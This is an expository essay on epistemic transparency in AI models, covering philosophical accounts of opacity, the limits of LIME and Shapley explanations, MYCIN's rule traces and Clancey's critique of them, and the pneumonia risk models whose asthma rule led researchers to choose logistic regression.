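# Epistemic transparency in AI models: reconstructing how a model reaches its conclusions

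## What epistemic transparency is, and why explaining one output does not provide it

A model is epistemically transparent to a person who can break its path from input to output into steps and judge whether those steps are acceptable, both individually and together. "Epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge". The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where it first described what scientists give up when computers do their long calculations, and it is now also applied to artificial intelligence. A hospital may use a model to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and a biologist may use one to predict a protein's shape, without either knowing how the model reached its answer. The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that even computer scientists have trouble explaining why a system turns a particular input into a particular output.

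A model's inference pathway is the sequence of intermediate quantities and operations by which it gets from input to output. A reconstruction is a human-readable description of that pathway and of the assumptions it rests on. Researchers have tried to reconstruct the pathways of systems as different as a 1970s program that advised on infections, a small network that adds numbers, and a present-day language model. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output, usually a list of the inputs that influenced it most. Local explanations are useful and much easier to produce than reconstructions, but a person can have a correct one and still be wrong about how the model works.

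### Trained models and written programs

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. To flag possible meningitis, a programmer might write a rule that triggers a warning when a patient has a temperature above 38 degrees and a stiff neck. Another programmer can read that rule, see what the variables stand for, ask why the threshold is 38, and object to it. Large programs get hard to follow, but somebody had a reason for most of the lines.

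Nobody writes the rules of a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) describes how one is made. The developers choose how many layers of simple units the network has, how the input becomes numbers, and which function each unit applies to the numbers it receives. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that usually starts out random. During training, a computer runs the network on one example after another, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The developers then fix the weights and test the network on data not used in training. If all goes well, they have a function that gives good answers, stored as a very long list of numbers.

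All of the arithmetic in this process can be inspected. A unit in the first layer might multiply a patient's age, rescaled to 0.7, by a weight of 1.2, multiply the blood pressure, rescaled to 0.4, by −0.5, add the two products and a constant of −0.3, and pass on the result, 0.34. A computer can log this calculation and every other one in the run. But a reader can do very little with the log, because no entry in it stands for a medical concept such as "stiff neck". Nobody gave the weight of 1.2 a meaning, and the 0.34 goes to the next layer, which combines it with hundreds of other numbers that have no agreed meaning either.

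Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five features that might make a network opaque: sheer size, continuous values, nonlinear functions, parameters without a defined meaning, and training on small batches of data whose order affects the result. He tests a feature by adding it to a kind of model that people find readable and checking whether the model stays readable. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, is nonlinear but still readable. A small naive Bayes classifier, which combines simple probabilities, is readable even with continuous values. But nobody can read a decision tree with a million nested conditions. Size alone is therefore enough to stop an expert from saying, on inspection, why a given input leads to a given output. It does not stop an expert from saying how training produced the parameters, since each probability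 in a huge naive Bayes classifier still comes from a simple count.

Søgaard's test identifies features that are sufficient on their own. It is less informative about how much the other features add in a network that has all five. Still, it implies that replacing a neural network with a "readable" model gains little in practice if the replacement is enormous.

### Opaque to whom

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines epistemic opacity, the opposite of transparency, and many later writers start from its definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, most of which run through too many calculations, too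 quickly, for any person or team to repeat or follow in practice.

His earlier book, *Extending Ourselves* (2004), defines the positive counterpart, transparency, as the ability to divide the process between a model's inputs and outputs into modular steps, each "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with the others" (quoted in Hajo Greif, *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*).

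Both definitions make transparency relative to a person, or at least an agent who knows things, although people often talk about black boxes as if opacity were a property of the model alone. Humphreys illustrates this with a mathematical proof. One reader counts a certain step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include, so the two readers differ in what they must know. Greif adds that transparency depends on the agent at two levels. Individuals differ in what they know and what they want from a model, and human beings in general can take in only so much information, a limit that no amount of schooling removes.

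The same model can therefore be clear to one profession and opaque to another. Engineers commonly treat decision trees, rule lists and linear models as inherently transparent and neural networks as inherently opaque. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, give the example of a molecular biologist who wants to understand how mutations in the genome lead to a disease. A decision tree and a neural network are probably equally opaque to her, because neither helps explain the mechanism that connects the mutations with the disease. Scientists who study human vision can even find a neural network more transparent than a set of symbolic rules, because the network shows how something that works a little like a brain could perform the task.

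Transparency does not depend on how satisfied the reader feels. A clinician may find an explanation clear and convincing even though it misdescribes the model. Readers differ in which elements they need to know about and in the standard by which they judge a step acceptable, but an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes, is the same for all of them.

### The algorithm, the code, the run and the world

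In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

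Her examples come mostly from scientific software. Climate modellers often add patches that make a program work but have no basis in theory, until nobody can say with confidence what algorithm the program follows. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that the field had not known about, even though people understood well enough what the packages ought to calculate. When a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, and reading the algorithm or the code will not reveal the fault.

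The developers of a neural network know its learning algorithm, and in a smaller network they can trace each unit's response to a new image. But they cannot say what rule the weights amount to, so they lack functional transparency for the trained network even when they can follow its computation number by number. Creel uses this to argue against Humphreys, who expected that dividing a computation into steps would also make the algorithm understandable. She points out that anyone can in principle step through any program, though a long one might take more than a lifetime, and that someone who has checked every step may still not see how the steps together produce the result. Being able to trace one path does not make a system transparent either, since the only path everyone can follow might be one that ends immediately in an error message.

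Her criticism counts against Humphreys's remark that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. It applies less to his definition, which already requires the steps to be acceptable together.

All three of Creel's forms of transparency concern the computation. Facchini and Termine object that such a scheme omits things that matter to people outside computer science, such as the quality of the information a system has extracted from its data. The philosopher Florian Boge makes a similar distinction between two kinds of opacity. In Greif's summary, h-opacity (for "how") is a lack of insight into how a model operates, and w-opacity (for "what") is a lack of insight into what it represents. Suppose a network predicts heart disease from photographs of the eye. An engineer could know in detail how training changed the weights and still have no idea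 whether the network responds to the width of the blood vessels or to the make of the camera. The make of the camera would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no sound connection with the disease. Conversely, a doctor might establish by carefully comparing photographs that the network responds to the vessels, yet know nothing about the layers between input and output.

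Boge regards w-opacity as a special problem of machine learning. People who write a simulation begin with a conception of what they want to simulate, so they know what their variables stand for, whereas people who train a network begin with data and have to work out afterwards how the network relates to the world.

Sullivan goes further and argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting what the model computes with the phenomenon it is used to study. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, whose workings are fully visible. Coins of two kinds sit on a board, and if fewer than 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After several rounds the board is segregated. Yet when Schelling published the model,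 it could not explain segregation in any actual city, because nobody had evidence that such preferences cause real people to move house. It showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism.

She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. Deep Patient, trained on the records of some 700,000 hospital patients, predicted a wide range of illnesses better than rival models but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients are tested doesn't help predict the disease. The model was apparently relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. A melanoma classifier has better support, since dermatologists have long known that a mole's appearance is evidence of cancer. The third network judged sexual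 orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each man in a pair, it identified the gay man in 91 per cent of cases, and its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But much of what it picked up was grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Since the opacity is the same in all three cases but the understanding differs, Sullivan concludes that opacity does not decide how much understanding a model gives. The comparison does not show that opacity can be ignored, however. Dermatologists' knowledge of moles supports the melanoma classifier only if the classifier bases its output on the mole, and someone has to check that it does. Sullivan accepts this, and uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that counted most, to expose a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by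 the snow in the background. Such maps need testing themselves before anyone relies on them. So a reconstruction has to describe the computation faithfully and give some reason to think that the computation relates to the real-world phenomenon being modelled.

### How LIME and Shapley values explain one output

The usual tools for explaining models are designed for a more modest task. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs no access to the model's weights. To explain one diagnosis, it makes many copies of the patient's data with some symptoms removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum with only a few terms to the model's outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the real patient. For a flu diagnosis, the doctor sees a short list such as sneeze, headache and no fatigue.

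Creel notes that such a list is a second model, a weighted sum of a few symptoms fitted to the diagnostic system's behaviour on cases close to this patient's. The system itself combined hundreds or thousands of small quantities, without producing a short list of symptoms or adding up their weights.

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee turned them into a popular tool for explaining models, SHAP, in 2017. The calculation starts from a baseline, a reference case with which to compare the patient. It switches the inputs to the patient's values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each switch. The change an input brings may depend on which inputs have already switched, so the calculation is repeated for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its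 average change across all orders. With n inputs there are n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, so for large models the tools estimate the average from a sample or use a mathematical shortcut. The values always add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output. In practice the baseline is often an average over many reference cases.

### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose that two models estimate a patient's risk from two factors, A and B, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1).

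Model M: risk = 0.1 + 0.3 × A × B

Model N: risk = 0.1 + 0.15 × A + 0.15 × B

In M the factors do harm only in combination. In N each factor adds its own share whether or not the other is there.

| Patient | Risk in M | Risk in N |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A alone | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B alone | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Both factors | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both models predict a risk of 0.4 for a patient with both factors and 0.1 for the baseline patient, who has neither, which leaves 0.3 to divide between A and B. In M, if A is added first, it changes nothing, and B then adds the whole 0.3. If B is added first, the contributions are reversed. Each factor's average contribution in M is therefore (0 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.15. In N, each factor adds 0.15 in either order. Both factors therefore have a Shapley value of 0.15 in both models.

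The calculation is correct, and the explanation is identical for both models. Yet for a patient with A alone, M predicts 0.1 and N predicts 0.25. A doctor who reads "A contributes 0.15" as a rule will be right about N but will put the risk in M at two and a half times what M predicts. The rule also fails for M if the patient with both factors gets rid of A. The estimate falls by 0.15 in N but by 0.3 in M, twice what the doctor would expect from the explanation.

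LIME does no better at revealing the rule. If all four combinations of A and B count equally in the fit, the best weighted sum for M gives A and B a weight of 0.15 each, exactly as for N. If cases close to the patient count for more, as they do in LIME, the weights for M rise from 0.15 towards 0.3. These weights differ from those for N, but a reader would take them to mean that each factor separately adds a larger share, not that the factors work only together. The only clue is the error of the fit, which is zero for N but, with equal counting, 0.075 for each of the four patients under M. A user who is shown only the weights cannot see this error.

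This is a general problem with weighted sums, which miss how variables depend on each other, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They borrow an example in which a person is told that a creature has six legs and four wings, and thinks it is a bee. Told instead that it has eight legs and no wings, the person thinks it is a spider, but needs both facts to change their mind. No pair of weights for legs and wings describes this well. They conclude that methods of this sort are at best reliable near one case and misleading about the model as a whole.

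Asking for more local explanations can reveal differences that a single one misses. If the baseline is a patient with A alone, factor B gets 0.3 in M and 0.15 in N, which shows that the two models differ. Extensions of the Shapley method can also measure the joint effect of pairs of inputs. With two factors, checking all four combinations tells us everything about a model's outputs. But thirty factors have more than a billion combinations, and a hospital record has many more than thirty entries. Somebody has to choose which comparisons to make, and choosing well requires at least a guess about the rule, which is the start of a reconstruction.

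### What a reconstruction needs

A reconstruction of model M would have to give the intermediate steps, the operations that connect them, and the assumptions about the data and the world that justify those operations. It would also have to include a test, either on new cases or by intervention, and specify the range in which the reconstruction holds.

M multiplies A by B, which gives 1 if the patient has both factors and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the result by 0.3 and adds 0.1. Multiplying A by B distinguishes M from N, but a list of important inputs leaves this step out, because A and B are the important inputs in both models. In a real network, no quantity is labeled "A × B", so a researcher has to find a pattern of activity that behaves like that product, and then show that the rest of the calculation uses it.

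Someone who knows every step of M still cannot judge whether to accept those steps without knowing where the training data came from. M gives a patient with A alone the same risk as a healthy one, 0.1. This may be because A is harmless by itself, or because the training data contained hardly any patients with A alone. The formula looks the same in either case. This is an example of what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, because the evidence needed to resolve it comes from outside the model, in medicine.

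A reconstruction must also make predictions that could prove wrong. The simplest test is to predict the output for patients who were not used to develop it, including some with A alone. A stronger test is an intervention, which deliberately changes an input or an internal quantity to see whether the output changes as the reconstruction predicts. For example, a researcher who believes that the network computes a product could leave both factors at 1, force the supposed product to 0, and expect the risk to drop from 0.4 to 0.1. If the risk stays at 0.4, the network gets its answer in some other way, even if the reconstruction fit all the earlier data.

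The range matters because different rules can agree over one set of cases and differ outside it. If M used the smaller of A and B instead of the product A × B, it would give the same answer for every patient whose factors are 0 or 1, so even the complete table above is not enough to distinguish the two rules. They can differ when the factors take values in between, as a blood measurement would. With A and B both at 0.5, the product rule gives a risk of 0.175 and the smaller-of-the-two rule gives 0.25. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified models of AI systems with Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Physicists know roughly where Newton's laws stop working, but the limits of simplified AI models tend to be unknown. Researchers working on explaining AI had mostly avoided finding those limits, at least when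 Mittelstadt and colleagues surveyed the field.

### Whether to insist on transparency

These demands are hard to meet, and for some systems nobody knows how. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that where opacity is permanent, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He thought scientists should instead improve their models by trial and error and treat the connection between the model and its solutions as a black box. This will seem reasonable to anyone who accepts reliabilism, the view that a reliable method can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its steps.

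Creel thinks that he gave up too early. She argues that the people who build and use these systems are right to keep asking for transparency. On some leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining something means identifying its parts and the causal relations between them, and a system that shows only its inputs and outputs reveals neither. Transparency also helps people catch errors, especially when they cannot check a result independently. Her opening example is the Large Hadron Collider, where software has to discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register every second. Physicists were considering neural networks for the sorting, and some called the prospect a nightmare. Trial and error is weak protection here because nobody can go back and examine a discarded collision.

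Creel's main point against Humphreys is that transparency is not all or nothing, and that having one form of it, even in part, may be enough for a particular job. She counts LIME's short lists as a partial form of functional transparency. If toe injuries appear on the list of reasons for predicting short-sightedness, a doctor can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing anything about the network's layers. Mittelstadt and colleagues would similarly accept local approximations, provided that the people who receive them know their limits. Neither argument shows that the list describes the model's rule, since a doctor looking at 0.15 and 0.15 still cannot tell M from N.

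Creel's other example shows how much a partial view can reveal. Google researchers took a network that recognised objects in photographs and ran it in reverse, gradually changing an image of random noise to raise the network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps lifting them, apparently because the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without an arm. As Creel says, the researchers would probably never have discovered this from the network's record of correct answers, because the arm was a good clue in those photographs. However, the pictures did not show which units to change, and the usual remedy in such cases is to retrain the network with photographs of dumbbells alone.

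## MYCIN: a medical program that showed every step but not the reasons for them

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. It first covered blood infections and later meningitis. People wrote all its rules, and the program could display them in English, so nobody had to search through weights to find out how it reached its advice. MYCIN is therefore a good case for asking how much a person gains from a complete record of a model's steps.

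### How the program worked

MYCIN stored most of its medical knowledge as if-then rules, about 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Edward Shortliffe gives a rule for identifying bacteria in *Details of the Consultation System*. If the organism's identity is uncertain, and it is rod-shaped, Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and aerobic, then it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1, which indicates how strongly a rule's conditions count against or for its conclusion.

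MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To find out which organism was causing an infection, it collected all the rules with conclusions about the organism's identity and checked their conditions. If it didn't yet know whether a condition held, finding out became a new goal, which it pursued by applying further rules or asking the doctor.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. The study was small and everyone worked from written summaries, but on cases like these MYCIN's rules produced advice at least as good as the specialists'.

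### One consultation, step by step

A doctor who wondered why MYCIN was asking a question could type WHY. The command grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, the team came to regard the command as essential, partly because doctors are morally and legally responsible for how they use a program's advice.

William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article he published in 1983, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. Question 23 was whether Smith was a compromised host, someone with weak defences against infection. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed. The user typed WHY again and got Rule 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, Smith has definitely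 not received corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune system.

A third WHY brought up Rule 543, which has four conditions. MYCIN had already established that the infection was meningitis, that it was bacterial, and that the evidence about the organism was only circumstantial. If Smith was also receiving corticosteroids, the cause might be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

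The user then answered no. Rule 343 established that Smith was not immunosuppressed, and Rule 395 established that Smith had not received corticosteroids, so Rule 543 did not apply. After the consultation, the user could ask whether MYCIN had considered steroids and follow the same chain back to question 23.

Another command, HOW, traced a conclusion back to the data. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show a user asking how MYCIN had established that an organism was Gram-negative. MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the user had answered. In another example, a user had entered *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and MYCIN listed the three rules that had raised that certainty to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74.

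MYCIN's explanations were direct English translations of the rules it had run, so they were more faithful than LIME's lists can be. But the explanation routines did not read the code that selected and applied those rules. Programmers had written their own understanding of that code into the routines, so the explanations would have been wrong if someone had changed one without updating the other.

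MYCIN thus showed the steps of its reasoning, from the doctor's answers to the final advice. But transparency in Humphreys's sense also requires that a person be able to judge those steps. The WHY command gave little help with that, as became clear when people tried to learn medicine from MYCIN.

### Teaching students from the same rules

Clancey joined the MYCIN team in 1975 and soon took on a tutoring program as his thesis project (*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, 1986). The program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. It used MYCIN's medical rules, about 450 by then, and some 200 more on how to conduct a lesson. Clancey explains in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that the student played the consultant. GUIDON presented a patient, the student asked for test results and suggested causes, and the program compared each suggestion with what MYCIN would have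 concluded from the same facts.

One exchange became a turning point for Clancey. A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing a 34-year-old patient's infection, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, although one of MYCIN's own rules lists *Neisseria* as a likely cause in patients between 15 and 55. The student had sensibly skipped ahead to a particular organism, but MYCIN had not yet determined whether the rule's other conditions held, because it always established that there was an infection, that it was meningitis and that it was bacterial before it considered particular organisms.

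GUIDON could not allow for this because MYCIN's rules did not mark which condition was the evidence. Another rule points to the bacterium *Diplococcus* in patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The rule's author included the age condition so that the program would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic, not because age has a medical connection with *Diplococcus* in that rule.

The chain of rules behind question 23 is just as mixed. In *NEOMYCIN*, a paper about MYCIN's successor, Clancey and Letsinger class Rules 343 and 395 as "screening rules", which spare the doctor unnecessary questions. Only Rule 543 describes how patients get a particular kind of meningitis, but all three rules looked alike on the screen.

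### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's simplest rules puzzled Clancey the most: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

The reason is that the body deposits tetracycline in growing bones and teeth, through a chemical process called chelation, and the drug permanently blackens the teeth. So the rule rests on some chemistry and on people not wanting black teeth. MYCIN contained neither, and typing WHY could not reveal them, because the program answered with only the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule served.

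Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a reason so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting a step in their thinking. They did not need to think about chelation with each patient, because it works the same way in all of them. Even a perfect copy of an expert's reasoning would therefore have omitted the reasons for the rules.

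He also saw that a justification has no natural end. A fuller account of the tetracycline rule would explain how chelation occurs, which would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Where to stop depends on what the listener knows and wants to do, and for most people the drug's effect on teeth is enough of an explanation.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. Support is the justification for a rule. Rule 543, for example, holds because steroids impair the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Structure is the set of categories that organise the rules. Taking steroids is one of several ways of being a compromised host, and the organisms in Rule 543 belong to the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Strategy is the plan for what to consider next, such as looking early for anything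 that widens the range of possible causes. MYCIN represented almost none of this explicitly. According to Clancey and Letsinger, it did not even record that *Diplococcus* is a bacterium.

What counts as support differs from rule to rule, and Clancey found four kinds of justification in MYCIN.

| Kind | What the rule rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Properties of a class of things | A Gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) |
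| Cause | A process that links condition and conclusion | A patient on steroids may have *E. coli* meningitis (0.4) |
| World fact | Common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant |
| Domain fact | A medical definition | If the gut absorbs an oral drug poorly, the patient has not had an adequate dose |

When a rule rests on a definition, a property or common knowledge, saying so is usually enough to justify it. Causal rules are harder to justify because they may rest on a well-understood mechanism, a known complication of an earlier illness, or a mere correlation, and the if-then form does not show which. The certainty factor does not help much, because in causal rules it generally combined how likely the cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing a treatment. A doctor who read "*E. coli* (0.4)" could not tell how much of the 0.4 came from each.

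MYCIN's lack of an explicit strategy showed in the order of its questions. In one consultation, it asked in succession about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, epiglottitis, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both concerned *Diplococcus*, but three questions about other organisms came between them. A doctor would have had some reason for this order, but MYCIN tried its rules by number, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them.

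The order of conditions inside a rule, by contrast, was often deliberate. Rule writers put "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" so that the program would move from general to specific. A user watching the questions could not tell whether their order was deliberate or accidental.

The word "explanation" tends to cover both a trace, which records the steps a program took, and a justification, which gives a reason to accept those steps. MYCIN produced an excellent trace but no justifications. A person needs to know the support for a step to judge it on its own, and the structure and strategy to judge how the steps fit together.

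### Changing a rule and breaking a rule

This made the program hard to maintain. In an early version of his article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify. For example, Rule 500 turns the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into evidence about the type of meningitis, using five ranges of values and a set of certainty factors for each. A physician new to MYCIN would have had no way of telling which of these numbers were chosen deliberately and which were mistakes.

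An expert briefly explained to Clancey the principle that low protein suggests an acute infection and high protein a severe or long-lasting one. MYCIN's developers had also decided that circumstantial evidence should still count, though for less, once the laboratory had seen an organism. Clancey and Letsinger found this principle written separately into 40 pairs of rules but not stated anywhere, so anyone who wanted to revise it had to notice it first and then edit every pair. To rebuild MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which separates strategy and structure from the medical rules, the team needed many hours with the original developers to work out what the rules were for.

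Without the reason for a rule, users could not tell when to break it. Suppose a young child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. Someone who knows that the rule against tetracycline exists to prevent black teeth can see that the infection is the greater danger because it might kill the child, but someone who has only the rule will withhold the drug.

Clancey attached notes to some rules for GUIDON, and one shows what a justification adds. Under Rule 578, *Pseudomonas* may be causing bacterial meningitis if the patient has serious burns. The physician Victor Yu explains in the note that a severe burn is sterile at first, that Gram-negative bacteria dominate by the third day, and that by the fifth they have invaded the tissue well below the surface. The rule has no condition about the age of the burn, so a doctor who had read the note would have reason to doubt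 the rule for a patient burned that morning.

Rules can fail when circumstances change. Meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, where doctors did not expect it because people were normally exposed to the fungus by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried it from there. Clancey points out that a doctor who knows how the disease spreads can work this out, but a rule about where the patient has travelled would miss it.

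A reliabilist could argue that MYCIN's results justified trusting it for patients like the ones in the test. But Yu and colleagues took their ten cases from the past records of a single county hospital, and a good score on those cases gives no warning when conditions change.

### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1983 Clancey treated support knowledge as an objective record of why a rule is correct. Ten years later he had given up this view and called such justifications design rationales, meaning people's accounts of why they built a model as they did, which should include what was wrong with the previous version. People can always produce more rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change, and none of them proves it correct. He also regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe,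 Blum, and Yu know."

His earlier article gave an example of a sound, easily remembered rule with a wrong explanation. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful. Even a correct explanation may not settle the details of a rule. Some versions of the tetracycline rule set the age limit at eight and others at seven, and the explanation about growing teeth fits both.

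Anyone who reconstructs how a neural network reaches its conclusions should expect both problems. A reconstruction that gives only the steps leaves its readers in the same position as GUIDON's students. The reasons are also harder to recover, because a trained network has no authors to ask, whereas Clancey could go back to the physicians who had written MYCIN's rules. Once the steps are known, it is easy to think of a plausible reason for them, so any proposed reason has to be tested separately.

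Clancey suggested such a test. If he could start again, he would give medical students the original MYCIN and some cases that showed what it could do, then challenge them to make it fail on new patients from the clinic and explain why it had failed.

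## The pneumonia risk models: a readable model reveals a dangerous inference

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University set out to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia. American hospitals had admitted more than 900,000 pneumonia patients in 1987, at a cost of over three billion dollars, and the researchers thought some of them could safely have stayed at home. They wanted a model that would identify such patients from what a doctor learns at the start. Bruce Buchanan, one of the researchers, had helped lead the MYCIN project, in which people wrote the rules by hand. This time, computers derived the rules from hospital records.

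### Eight methods on the same patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11 per cent of whom died there. The researchers used 46 items for each patient, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They built the models from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

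One of the methods was logistic regression, a standard tool in medical statistics, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Another was a small neural network with about 600 weights. A rule learner searched the records for if-then rules. One rule predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level, and another predicted death for patients with very low blood pressure. Each rule had a certainty factor, as in MYCIN, but the learner calculated it from the training patients. Anyone could read a single rule, but the finished sets contained between 90 and 427 rules.

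Since doctors would use the model to decide whom to send home, the researchers counted the patients who died after a model predicted they would survive. Among the roughly 30 per cent of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent died. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other, and the neural network, logistic regression or a kind of decision tree always had the lowest. The researchers calculated that they would need to test about 450,000 patients, on average, to reliably distinguish logistic regression from one of the other models.

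The neural networks had a clearer lead on a second dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The dataset covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had stayed at home. The models had to predict a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a dire outcome above a random patient without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.0. An average of ten neural networks scored 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

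That gap probably exaggerates the networks' advantage. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as many training patients, and the researchers suspected that their way of selecting variables had lowered its score on the full set. The rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the networks. Still, the networks scored highest, and at one setting they would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, while doctors had sent home 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that the United States would have saved about 1.5 billion dollars a year if its emergency departments had followed such advice.

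However, 132 of those 394 patients had been in hospital, and the calculation assumed that they would have done just as well at home. All the patients in the 1997 study had been in hospital, so it relied on a similar assumption, which it stated openly. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, gave the same warning about the rule learner. The only sure way to test the assumption would have been to send patients home at random, including very sick ones, which no ethical researcher would do.

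### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, had trained the neural network. He said in a Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that a friend working on the rule learner found it had produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The rule matched the records, in which asthmatics had died at almost half the rate of other patients.

The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. When they heard about the rule at the next meeting, they suggested why the records might show the opposite. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing, so they notice the symptoms early, and they already have a doctor. Hospital staff treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. This care was apparently good enough to outweigh the danger from asthma.

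So the records reflected the combined effect of asthma and the treatment asthmatics received. A model trained on them would correctly predict that asthmatics usually survive, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why the group rejected the neural network. It had learned from the same records as the rule learner, so it had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics. Caruana was more worried about similar patterns that the rule learner had missed, because nobody would know to look for them. If pregnant women had also received especially good care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too. Logistic regression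 had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its mistake was a single negative weight that anyone could see and change to zero or a positive number. The group chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate than the network.

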